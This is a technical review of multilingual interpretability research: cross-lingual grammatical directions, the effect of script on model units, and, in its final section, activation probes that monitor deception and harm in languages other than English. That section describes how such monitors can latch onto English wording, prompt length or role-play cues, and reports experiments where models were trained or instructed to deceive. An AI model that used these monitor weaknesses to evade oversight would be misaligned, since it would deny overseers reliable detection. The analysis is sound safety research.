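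Sparse autoencoders could also help test whether Spanish passives prime English ones through shared structure or through the translation of *por* as "by". A researcher could look for one feature that responds to passives in both languages and another that responds to *por* in any construction, then switch each off separately while the model reads *El camión es perseguido por el taxi*. If the priming disappeared only when the passive feature was off, translating *por* as "by" could not explain it.

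## Transfer of grammatical subspaces and typological distance

After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers still have to find out which of its features matter for grammar. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from the model's behavior instead. DAS searches the activations for a direction, or one-dimensional subspace, along which changing the value makes the model switch from *is* to *are*.

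Boguraev and colleagues learned such directions in one language and applied them to others, using 15 languages, four models and three constructions. The directions often worked across languages, and worked better between those with similar grammar. They conclude that the models share abstract grammatical mechanisms across languages and that grammatical similarity governs how much is shared. The evidence for sharing is good, at least for number agreement. The role of grammatical similarity is much less clear, because languages with similar grammar also tend to have similar words.

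### Learning a direction

DAS needs pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. "The man near the cabinet" is the base, which calls for *is*, and "The men near the cabinet" is the source, which calls for *are*. Let *b* be the model's activation at one layer and word of the base, *s* the activation at the same place in the source, and *a* a direction of length 1. DAS replaces *b* with

*b*\* = *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*) *a*.

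The product *s*·*a* multiplies the matching entries of *s* and *a* and adds the results, which gives the value of *s* along *a*. The formula replaces the base's value along *a* with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to *a* unchanged. Training adjusts only *a*, not the model, to make the source's verb as probable as possible after the replacement.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let *a* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = (2, 1) and *s* = (9, 2).

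- *b*·*a* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- *s*·*a* = 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7
- *b*\* = (2, 1) + (7 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

Suppose the model's activations for an Italian pair are (1, 6) in the singular and (4, 10) in the plural. Their values along *a*, the direction learned from English, are 5.4 and 10.4, a difference of the same size as in English. If the Italian plural were (5, 3) instead, its value along *a* would be 5.4, the same as the singular's. The model would still distinguish singular from plural, but not along the English direction.

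To measure the effect, Boguraev and colleagues use a log odds ratio from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a set of tests for methods like DAS:

odds = log [ P(*is*) / P(*are*) before × P(*are*) / P(*is*) after ].

If the probabilities of *is* and *are* go from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.2, the result is log(4 × 2), or about 2.1. Zero means no effect. The value can be high even if the prediction doesn't flip. For example, a change from 0.8 and 0.01 to 0.4 and 0.2 gives 3.7, although *is* remains more likely.

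Because DAS searches for any direction that changes the output, it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) for a singular subject and (4, 0) for a plural one, but only the second number can affect the verb in later layers. Copying the plural's value along the direction (0.71, 0.71) turns (0, 0) into (2, 2). The second number now changes the verb, although it never differs between normal sentences. Boguraev and colleagues intervened in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, where Makelov and colleagues argue this problem is less likely.

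### Three constructions and three controls

| Construction | English example | Next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man / The men near the cabinet" | *is* / *are* | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because" | *he* / *she* | 13 |
| Object question | "I know that / what she saw" | *the* / period | 7 |

"I know what she saw" is complete because *what* is the object of "saw," but "I know that she saw" still needs an object.

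The four models, which have 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, were mGPT and Tiny Aya, both trained to be multilingual, and two versions of Llama 3.2. The models scored at least 90 percent on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. For each combination, Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction at every layer and at three positions in the sentence. They tested each direction on 100 new sentence pairs per language and kept the strongest effect across layers.

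The sample of 15 languages is fairly narrow. The tests of number agreement and object questions use only Indo-European languages, and half of the 12 used for number agreement are Romance. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the gender test.

There were three controls:

- **Random labels** keep the sentence but measure the effect on unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give* instead of *is* and *are*.
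- **Other constructions** apply a direction learned for one construction, such as number agreement, to another, such as pronoun gender.
- **New labels** replace the predicted words with others that follow the same rule, such as *has* and *have*.

### Transfer above the controls

In every model and at every position, the directions had a significantly larger effect in other languages than on random labels or other constructions. These two controls are weak, however, because there is no reason for a direction trained to favor *are* over *is* to favor *give* over *dog*. They rule out an intervention that merely disturbs the output, but not one tied to particular verbs.

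New labels are a harder test, since a direction that only promotes *are* and its translations should not promote *have*. The number directions passed this test in all four models. For object questions, the new labels were a comma instead of a period and *a* instead of *the*, and transfer was significantly above random labels in only 4 of 12 comparisons. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and the very strong effects within each language, which make transfer look weak by comparison. Another reason may be that the directions partly promote periods. Boguraev and colleagues did not run this test for pronoun gender because they found no suitable alternatives to "he" and "she" across languages.

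The new labels also leave the beginning of the sentence unchanged, so a direction could still depend on the nouns in the training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this on English questions and similar constructions. DAS directions did not generalize to sentences with entirely different vocabulary, while activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results.

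The evidence that common ancestry explains the transfer is mixed. Directions worked significantly better within a language family than across families in 7 of 12 comparisons for number agreement, 6 of 12 for pronoun gender and none of 12 for object questions, where each family has only two or three languages. Languages with similar patterns of transfer also did not group neatly by family.

### Typological distance

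Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested whether grammatical similarity predicts transfer better. They took each language's grammatical features from lang2vec, a tool that represents them as a list of numbers, and calculated the distance between the lists. They then fitted a regression:

effect = baseline + β × distance + γ × model size + δ × distance × model size + adjustments for the training language, the test language and the model.

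A negative β means that transfer weakens as grammatical distance grows. It was negative and significant at all nine positions.

| Construction | β at the three positions, in sentence order |
|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58, −0.56, −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46, −0.32, −0.50 |
| Object question | −0.54, −0.78, −1.04 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds ratio when distance increases by one standard deviation. A coefficient of −0.32 divides the odds ratio by about 1.4, and −1.04 divides it by about 2.8. Model size had no significant effect of its own. Distance mattered slightly more in larger models at three of the nine positions, but a trend across four models is weak evidence.

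The slopes may be too steep. Boguraev and colleagues say the regression covers each pair of training and test languages. If these pairs include languages tested on themselves, those cases combine a distance of zero with the strongest effects, and they would produce a negative slope even if all other languages transferred equally well. The slopes are steepest for object questions, which also had unusually strong effects within a language.

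The significance tests may also overstate significance. Seven languages form only 21 pairs, but measuring transfer in both directions in four models gives 168 measurements. The regression adjusts for each language and each model but not for each pair, so it treats the four models' results for Dutch and German as largely separate evidence.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained agreement probes on XGLM in 17 languages, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations in the other languages. On average, each language's direction strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences more than random directions did. This advantage seemed to decline with typological distance, with *p* = 0.0006 when the 272 ordered language pairs were treated as independent. But each language appears in 32 pairs, and when Rahbar accounted for this by randomly reassigning whole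 languages instead of pairs, *p* rose to 0.155.

The same study found that the accuracy of probes in other languages fell with distance (*r* = −0.66), but so did their accuracy in the language they were trained on (*r* = −0.74). The Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes did no better than guessing in their own languages, so they had nothing to transfer. Without these four languages, the correlation was −0.47, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.18. But they were among the five most distant languages, so removing them narrowed the range of distances and would have weakened the correlation anyway.

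Rahbar's results don't refute those of Boguraev and colleagues, who used DAS instead of probes and whose regression adjusts for languages that yield weak directions. But randomly reassigning languages in their data would be an easy way to check their results.

The distance measure also has problems. Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) point out in *URIEL+* that URIEL, the database behind lang2vec, gives a syntactic distance of 0.71 between Croatian and Serbian, which have nearly the same grammar, but only 0.46 between English and French. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* that URIEL has no grammatical or phonological data for 31 percent of its languages. According to *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025), one version of URIEL's data fills gaps using the most similar languages. This can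 make similar languages look even more alike. Missing data probably matters less here, because most of these languages are widely studied.

Reducing grammar to one number also discards a lot of information. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026), a distance calculated from lang2vec explained about 1 percent of the variation in transfer to languages left out of the training data. Token overlap explained about 4 percent, and a model using the full set of typological features explained 49 percent. Individual features may therefore matter a lot even where overall distance doesn't, although a model with that many features might also use them to recognize language families.

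### Hub languages

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, found that directions learned from common English constructions tended to work well on others, while directions learned from other constructions worked well on rare ones. The multilingual study tested for the same pattern in mGPT, with the hypothesis that languages with more training text would be better sources. Instead, languages that were good sources also tended to be good targets. Boguraev and colleagues call these languages hubs. A language's hub score is the average of its strength as a source and as a target. Its centrality is its average closeness to the other languages in lang2vec.

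| Correlation between | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Object question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength as source and as target | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Hub score and centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

These correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages, and Boguraev and colleagues call them suggestive. With seven languages, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.96. For pronoun gender, the amount of training text predicts the hub score almost as well as centrality does.

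The link between hubs and centrality also adds little to what the regression shows. If transfer weakens with distance, languages that are close to the others on average will have strong transfer on average. Which languages are central also depends on the sample. A Romance language has five close relatives among the 12 languages used for number agreement, and if the sample had included six Turkic languages instead of the Romance ones, Turkish might have been the hub.

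### Grammar or vocabulary?

Translation could explain the transfer, as in the priming experiments, because the test sentences are close translations of one another. The direction may depend on the model's link between "men" and Italian *uomini* rather than on the subject's grammatical number. This is a realistic concern because the 2023 paper that introduced DAS found a perfect match for whether one word's meaning entails another's, then discovered that this representation could be split into parts that encoded the identity of each word.

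Boguraev and colleagues argue that translation can't explain why transfer is stronger between grammatically similar languages. Italian *uomini* translates "men" as well as Dutch *mannen* does, so a direction based only on translation should work equally well in both languages.

This assumes that a model learns all translations equally well. It may align "men" more closely with *mannen* because the words look alike, or because English and Dutch share many other words. In the study's data, typological distance was significantly correlated with differences in tokens, cognates (words with a common origin) and the grammatical features in a second database, Grambank. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few languages to separate these factors. A translation-based direction could therefore produce the same gradient.

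The overlap between grammar and vocabulary also appears outside their sample. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) compared 263 languages in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Similarity in basic vocabulary had a correlation of 0.87 with how closely languages are related and 0.57 with similarity in Grambank's grammatical features.

The results for pronoun gender make vocabulary a particularly plausible explanation. To choose between "he" and "she" after "Mary lied because," a model needs to know that Mary is usually a woman's name. It is not obvious why that knowledge would transfer better between languages with similar word order. Shared names would explain the better transfer more directly, since the example sentences in German, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian all contain *Maria*.

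In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) showed that shared vocabulary can cause transfer. They trained small models, each on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. They then trained each model to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, and tested it on the same task in the other language. Guessing would score 33 percent.

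| Tokens shared with English | Spanish (%) | Chinese (%) | Arabic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that normally overlap | 74.6 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| The half with the most similar meanings | 74.0 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| None | 42.7 | 36.4 | 32.9 |

Even Chinese and Arabic text shares tokens with English, often because it contains English words. Two languages with different scripts may therefore still have shared tokens during training.

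The strongest evidence against a purely lexical explanation is that Boguraev and colleagues also found transfer above the controls between languages with different scripts. "Men" and Russian *мужчины* have no letters in common, so a direction that works for both can't be detecting a shared token in the test sentences. Shared tokens elsewhere in the training text may have helped the model represent English and Russian similarly, but the resulting signal for grammatical number could still be abstract.

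Transfer to *has* and *have* rules out a direction that only promotes forms of "be." Together with the transfer between scripts, it is good evidence that the models have a number signal that is not tied to one script or one verb. This agrees with what Ferrando and Costa-jussà found for English and Spanish. Reporting the new-label results separately for languages with different scripts would strengthen this evidence. But neither result explains why transfer is stronger between some languages than others.

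Other studies make it plausible that grammar contributes. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared 36 pairs of models, each trained on a single language, so shared tokens could not link the languages during training. The models still represented sentences more similarly when their languages were closer in syntax (*r* = −0.60 with syntactic distance). Syntactic distance was correlated with ancestry and geography here too, and the paper doesn't try to separate their effects. Blaschke and colleagues had enough languages to include several measures in one regression. For parsers, which analyze sentence structure, grammatical similarity remained among the best predictors of transfer (an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.34 for word overlap). This is the best evidence that grammar has an effect of its own, but it concerns parsing accuracy, not directions that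 control a language model's predictions.

A number signal that doesn't depend on vocabulary could still represent meaning instead of grammar, because the word for "men" refers to more than one man in every language. Comparing "the glasses are" with German *die Brille ist* would distinguish these possibilities, since both phrases can refer to the same object but only the English noun is plural. If a direction learned from ordinary English nouns classified "glasses" as plural and *Brille* as singular, it would represent grammatical number.

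### Choosing languages that separate the explanations

Blaschke and colleagues found that all closely related languages in their sample have similar syntax, while unrelated languages may or may not. Almost no language pairs have many cognates but very different grammar, so adding languages at random would not solve the problem. Researchers need close relatives that differ in one relevant feature, along with unrelated languages that share it.

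The dual, a separate form for exactly two, is a suitable feature for number agreement. Slovene has three third-person forms of "be", *je* for one, *sta* for two and *so* for more, while Croatian has only *je* and *su*. Standard Arabic also has a dual but is unrelated to Slovene.

| Languages | Shared vocabulary | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian and Czech | much | neither |
| Croatian and Slovene | much | only Slovene |
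| Slovene and Arabic | little | both |
| Croatian and Arabic | little | only Arabic |

A researcher would learn a direction that separates singular from plural in each language and test it in the others. If transfer depends on the number system, the Arabic direction should work better in Slovene than in Croatian, and the Croatian direction better in Czech than in Slovene. Croatian is more closely related to Slovene than to Czech, so if transfer depends on vocabulary instead, the Croatian direction should work better in Slovene.

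Four languages would not be enough, because Slovene could differ from Croatian for other reasons, such as having less training text. The same design works for other features, such as noun case. Bulgarian has lost most of the cases that its relative Russian keeps, while Finnish, which is related to neither, has many.

Boguraev and colleagues could already make one such comparison with the directions they trained for pronoun gender. Japanese shares many written characters with Chinese, but its grammar is much closer to that of Korean, which has a different script. If directions trained on Japanese worked better in Korean than in Chinese, shared characters could not be the reason.

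## The same language written in two scripts

Serbian speakers write "woman" as *žena* in Latin letters or *жена* in Cyrillic. The grammar and vocabulary are the same in both scripts, so comparing two versions of a text isolates the effect of script. In most comparisons between languages, grammar and vocabulary differ too.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted text in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters. The neurons and features most selective for a language mostly differed between its two scripts, and the researchers conclude that models organize languages around surface form. Their findings are compatible with the evidence for shared grammatical features and for number directions that work across scripts, because units chosen for responding to one language are the least likely to encode anything that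 languages share.

### Choosing language-selective units

For each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature, Verma and colleagues recorded *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, the share of tokens in language *k* on which it was active. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

*q*<sub>*k*</sub> = *p*<sub>*k*</sub> / (sum of *p* over all languages)

entropy = −Σ *q*<sub>*k*</sub> ln *q*<sub>*k*</sub>.

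Entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly in one language. The researchers discarded neurons that were not very active in any language, then kept the 1 percent with the lowest entropy. The invented neurons below illustrate this with three languages.

| Unit responds to | English | Hindi | Russian | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari letters | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Plural nouns | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
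| Latin letters | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Latin letters, after romanizing Hindi and Russian | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.10 |

The plural unit has the highest entropy possible with three languages, so this method would never select it. The method also selects very few sparse autoencoder features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied a similar version to Llama-3.2-1B and selected only 540 of about two million features.

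### Romanizing and shuffling

Verma and colleagues selected units twice, first with every language in its usual script and then with the text romanized. They measured the overlap between the two sets by Jaccard similarity, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for their feature lists. Two sets of 100 units that share 40 contain 160 distinct units in total, so their similarity is 40/160, or 0.25.

In Llama-3.2-1B, similarity was typically below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and near zero between romanized text and English. Even removing the accents from romanized text changed much of the set. The model therefore doesn't seem to process romanized Hindi as either ordinary Hindi or English.

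Verma and colleagues call the sets "near-disjoint," which is too strong for the higher values. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.3 share almost half of their neurons, while two random sets, each containing 1 percent of the neurons, would have a similarity of about 0.005.

The method can also exaggerate the effect of script, because a unit's entropy depends on all the languages. In the last two rows of the table, a unit that responds to Latin letters looks specific to English until Hindi and Russian are romanized, even though the English text stays the same. This probably happened in the experiment, since some English neurons were selective only in the native-script run and romanization leaves English almost unchanged. To avoid the problem, one could keep the same units and compare their activity on the two versions of Hindi.

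Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Korean and Russian, the similarity between units selected on original and shuffled text was often above 0.7. Units that detect letters or common words should be this stable, but units that track the language of the text could be too. The result shows that most of these units don't depend on word order.

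### Typology and interventions

Next, Verma and colleagues tested whether the units' activity reflects grammar. They used each unit's average activation in a language to predict that language's features in lang2vec, the tool that Boguraev and colleagues used to measure grammatical distance. Units selective in both scripts predicted ancestry, syntax and phonology best. Sparse autoencoder features could predict ancestry even in early layers, but could predict phonology mainly in the deepest layers.

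Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that linguistic abstraction emerges gradually with depth. But the regression has only one data point per language, and a unit can predict a grammatical feature without representing it. For example, a unit that responds to common words in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali would help predict that a language puts the verb last, because all three do.

They also intervened on neurons while the models processed English and Hindi. They zeroed the activations of neurons that stayed selective after shuffling. For neurons from the romanization experiment, they replaced the activations in one language with the average from the other. The table shows perplexity after each intervention divided by perplexity before it. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

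| Model | Text | Stable under shuffling, set to zero | Selective in both scripts, replaced | Selective only in native script, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 2.79 | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hindi | 4.35 | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | English | 3.05 | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hindi | 1.11 | 2.23 | 0.68 |

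The results for script mostly conflict with Verma and colleagues' conclusion that the units that matter most for generating text are stable under surface changes. In five of the six rows, replacing neurons selective only in the native script had a larger effect than replacing those selective in both scripts. The direction of the effect also varies. The same intervention on Hindi cut perplexity by two thirds in one Llama model and raised it almost eightfold in the other.

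The perplexity measurements may be unreliable. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the shuffling-stable neurons to zero raised English perplexity by 272 points, or 12 percent, which implies a starting perplexity above 2,000. Models of this size normally score in the tens on ordinary English. In Gemma, setting an equal number of random neurons to zero cut English perplexity by more than two thirds.

Turning off the shuffling-stable neurons made Llama-3.2-1B mix scripts within Hindi words in the text it generated. For instance, it started the word for "criminal" with a Devanagari letter and finished it in Latin letters. Turning off random neurons did not cause this, so the shuffling-stable neurons probably help keep the script consistent.

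### Larger models

The similarity between native and romanized text was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For sets of equal size, this means the share of each set also found in the other rose from about 20 to 40 percent. Both similarity scores were still well below the score of about 0.60 after shuffling. Gemma-2-9B showed the same general pattern.

A model might use different units for romanized text simply because it fails to capture the text's meaning. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference translation.

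| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues argue that these scores rule out poor understanding as the explanation. That is reasonable for Russian, but both models evidently understood little of the romanized Japanese. Low overlap is therefore good evidence of separate processing only when the model understands the language in both scripts.

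### Counting all active features

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, objects that romanizing other languages changes both the script and how natural the text is. Serbian is a cleaner test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin, and converting between them loses nothing. Karne compared all the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token of 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B, without selecting for language. The features for the same Serbian sentence in its two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.73, higher than the 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase.

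Most sentences end in a period, whatever the script, so some overlap is guaranteed. An earlier study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), gives a baseline for this. In the same model, with a different set of autoencoders, the similarity across scripts was 0.65 for the same sentence and about 0.21 for unrelated sentences. In the smallest Gemma model (270 million parameters), the similarity for the same sentence was only 0.50, so here too the overlap grew with model size.

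The contrast with Verma and colleagues' results is partly due to how features were selected. A feature that responds to plurals in every language counts toward Karne's overlap, but the entropy measure excludes it. The studies also used different models and languages, so it isn't clear how much selection contributes. Applying the entropy measure to Serbian in both scripts would show this.

Features that languages share can still depend on script. Karne also looked at features whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At layer 16, they were inactive for about 21 percent of the matching Serbian sentences in either script. At layer 53, the figures were 25.6 percent for Latin and 34.6 percent for Cyrillic. Karne suggests models have seen less Serbian in Cyrillic. These labels describe topics such as "political leaders," so the result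 doesn't show whether features for number or subjecthood are equally sensitive to script.

### Testing grammar in both scripts

To find out whether a grammatical representation depends on script, researchers have to change the script used in a grammatical test. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) did this for part-of-speech tagging with mBERT. After training on Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, the model correctly tagged 91.1 percent of Hindi words written in Devanagari, so a difference in script doesn't always prevent transfer.

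The model did much worse on romanized text. A version trained on ordinary Hindi and English scored 86.6 percent on text mixing the two languages when the Hindi was in Devanagari, but only 50.4 percent when it was romanized. Training on romanized examples raised the score on romanized text to 85.6 percent. However, Pires and colleagues trained the whole model, not just a probe, so it may have learned to handle romanized Hindi during this training.

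A probe on an unchanged model would avoid this ambiguity. In Serbian, *žena spava* means "the woman sleeps" and *žene spavaju* means "the women sleep." A researcher could train a probe for grammatical number on Latin-script text, then apply it to the same sentences in Cyrillic. The endings *-a* and *-e* look identical in both scripts but are encoded as different characters. The table gives the likely explanation for each result.

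| Latin-trained probe on Cyrillic | New probe trained on Cyrillic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The model represents number similarly in both scripts. |
| fails | works | The formats differ, or each probe relies on the endings in its own script. |
| fails | fails | The model may not understand the Cyrillic text well enough. |

An intervention would test whether the model also uses the shared representation. If it does, shifting the activations toward the plural along a number direction learned from Latin text should make the model prefer the plural *спавају* to the singular *спава* in Cyrillic. Failure would be informative only if the model normally gets Cyrillic agreement right.

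Some evidence suggests that models can control script separately from content. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, gave Llama-3.1-8B romanized Hindi prompts and replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those from matching Devanagari prompts. When they did this at every step, the model answered in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Adding a single direction at each layer also switched the script while largely preserving the meaning.

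Gurgurov and colleagues also found that when models convert a word from one non-Latin script to another, a romanized form often appears among the late layers' predictions before the final spelling does. *RomanLens* (2025) reports similar intermediate forms in other tasks, though not for Chinese. Models therefore have some link between native and romanized spellings, even though the most language-selective units differ between the two. Neither study tested grammatical features.

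### Separating script, tokenization and grammar

Changing the script usually changes how a tokenizer splits the text. In Karne's sentences, Serbian averages 1.98 tokens per word in Latin script and 2.26 in Cyrillic. The difference in token counts explained only about 3 percent of the variation in feature overlap between sentences. Sentence length is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in overlap, but which tokens the model receives or where the tokenizer splits a word could still affect them.

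An artificial script can keep the token boundaries the same. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) made a copy of a language by replacing every token with a new symbol. The copy had the same word order and token boundaries as the original but shared no tokens with it. They trained small models on both versions, then trained them to do tasks using only the original. The models did about as well on the copy as they did when trained on the tasks in the copy itself.

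When the copy also had a different word order, however, the lack of shared tokens lowered part-of-speech tagging scores by more than 40 F1 points. Script and word order therefore interact, which testing each separately would not show. A full comparison needs four versions of the text: the original, one with a new script, one with a new word order and one with both.

Romanization also combines several effects, giving languages the same letters, more tokens in common and similar spellings for words that sound alike. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects with a cipher that shifts romanized letters by a different amount in each language, which keeps the shared alphabet but removes the similar spellings. The researchers trained models from scratch on eight related languages in several scripts, then trained and tested them on tagging in other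 languages. Average F1 was 76.7 percent in the original scripts, 87.7 percent with the cipher and 88.4 percent with ordinary romanization. Most of the benefit for this task therefore came from familiar characters rather than similar-sounding words.

Comparisons between different languages rarely separate the effect of script from that of linguistic distance. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (2020), a model trained on tasks in Finnish and Estonian did almost twice as well on Livvi, which uses the Latin script, as on related languages in Cyrillic. The paper attributes this to script. But Komi, one of the Cyrillic languages, is also much more distant from Finnish than Livvi is. Testing Komi in Latin letters as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

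The proposed test of the dual in Slovene, Croatian and Arabic has the same problem. If an Arabic number direction works poorly in Slovene, the cause could be the change of script rather than a difference in how the model represents number. Researchers could first measure transfer from Croatian to Serbian, which has nearly the same grammar, with the Serbian text written in Latin script and then in Cyrillic. Comparing the two results would roughly estimate how much transfer is lost when only the script changes. They could also test Arabic in both Arabic and Latin script, after checking that the model understands romanized Arabic.

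## Deception and harm monitors used outside English

Developers train most activation monitors on English text, but people also write to deployed models in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, which differ from English in vocabulary, grammar and sometimes script. An activation monitor is a probe that runs while the model works. It takes the activation *h* at one layer and token, often the last token of the prompt, and calculates a score such as *w*·*h* + *b*, with weights *w* and a constant *b* learned from labeled examples. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. This takes little compute. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a prompt took a model about 1.2 percent of the time it took to generate a response and have another model judge it.

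The monitor may learn English wording along with harm. If most of the harmful requests in its training data contain words like "weapon" or "steal," weights that detect those words will give high accuracy. To measure how well word frequencies alone identify harmful requests, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on them and compared it with probes trained on activations. On 800 requests from a different source, the word classifier had an AUROC of 0.607, while the probes on four models had 0.873 to 0.886. The probes had therefore learned more than the vocabulary of their training set. But the requests were in English, so a probe could still depend on how English speakers phrase harmful requests.

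### When two properties always coincide

If two properties always occur together in a probe's training data, high accuracy can't show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game. A model reads a secret value, 0 or 1, in its system prompt. It should give the true value to a user who claims to be an ally and the false one to a user who claims to be a rival. In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and the letters' meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

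| User | Secret value | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The secret value and the required answer are identical there, so a probe for the required answer would have exactly the same training data. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones, so exchanging the two reverses every comparison. On rival trials, therefore,

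AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs, but a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still decodable, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. Because the prompt states the secret value, the second probe may only be decoding a copy of it.

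Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow. On two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and tested two probes on one version of the instructions. The first probe was trained on that version and the second on a different one. Both were 100 percent accurate with allies, but with rivals the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the second had 0.986.

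If every lie in a deception probe's English training data follows an instruction to play a role, then lying, role-playing and the English words for role-playing all have the same label. Testing the probe in Russian changes the words, but lying and role-playing still occur together.

### Lies about capital cities in five languages

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used Qwen2.5-1.5B to train a deception probe on English prompts about capital cities. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

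Instead of using the activations directly, Nyoma compared each one with the activations for 48 neutral English prompts. The probe received the 48 cosine similarities,

cos(*h*, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *h*·*a*<sub>*i*</sub> / (‖*h*‖ ‖*a*<sub>*i*</sub>‖),

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation for neutral prompt *i*. The same method let Nyoma compare models whose activations have different dimensions.

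Elsewhere in the study, Nyoma made models lie by setting up a fiction game in which a false statement counted as true and telling them to stay in character. To get honest answers, Nyoma asked the question directly. The prompts in the other languages appear to follow this format, but Nyoma does not give their wording or the number of facts.

The result is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on English words, especially since Russian and Chinese use different scripts. It is much weaker evidence that the probe detects lying, because the role-play instruction means the same thing in every language. Subject probes have the same problem with animacy.

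Lie prompts were also longer than honest ones. To remove this cue, Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts, raising their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, the same as the lie prompts' average. The AUROC stayed at 1.000 in all four languages. However, only the honest prompts contained filler, so the control replaced one cue with another. The table shows whether each cue alone could separate lies from honest answers in all five languages.

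| Cue | Original test | Length-matched test |
|---|---|---|
| English words | no | no |
| Prompt length | yes | no |
| Filler | no | yes |
| Role-play instruction | yes | yes |

When Nyoma trained a probe on Qwen and applied it to Phi-3, adding filler lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0. The probe may have relied on prompt length, or the filler may have distorted the result, since Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to it. Nyoma leaves this unresolved. A cleaner control would add the same filler to both kinds of prompt and match their length with other neutral text.

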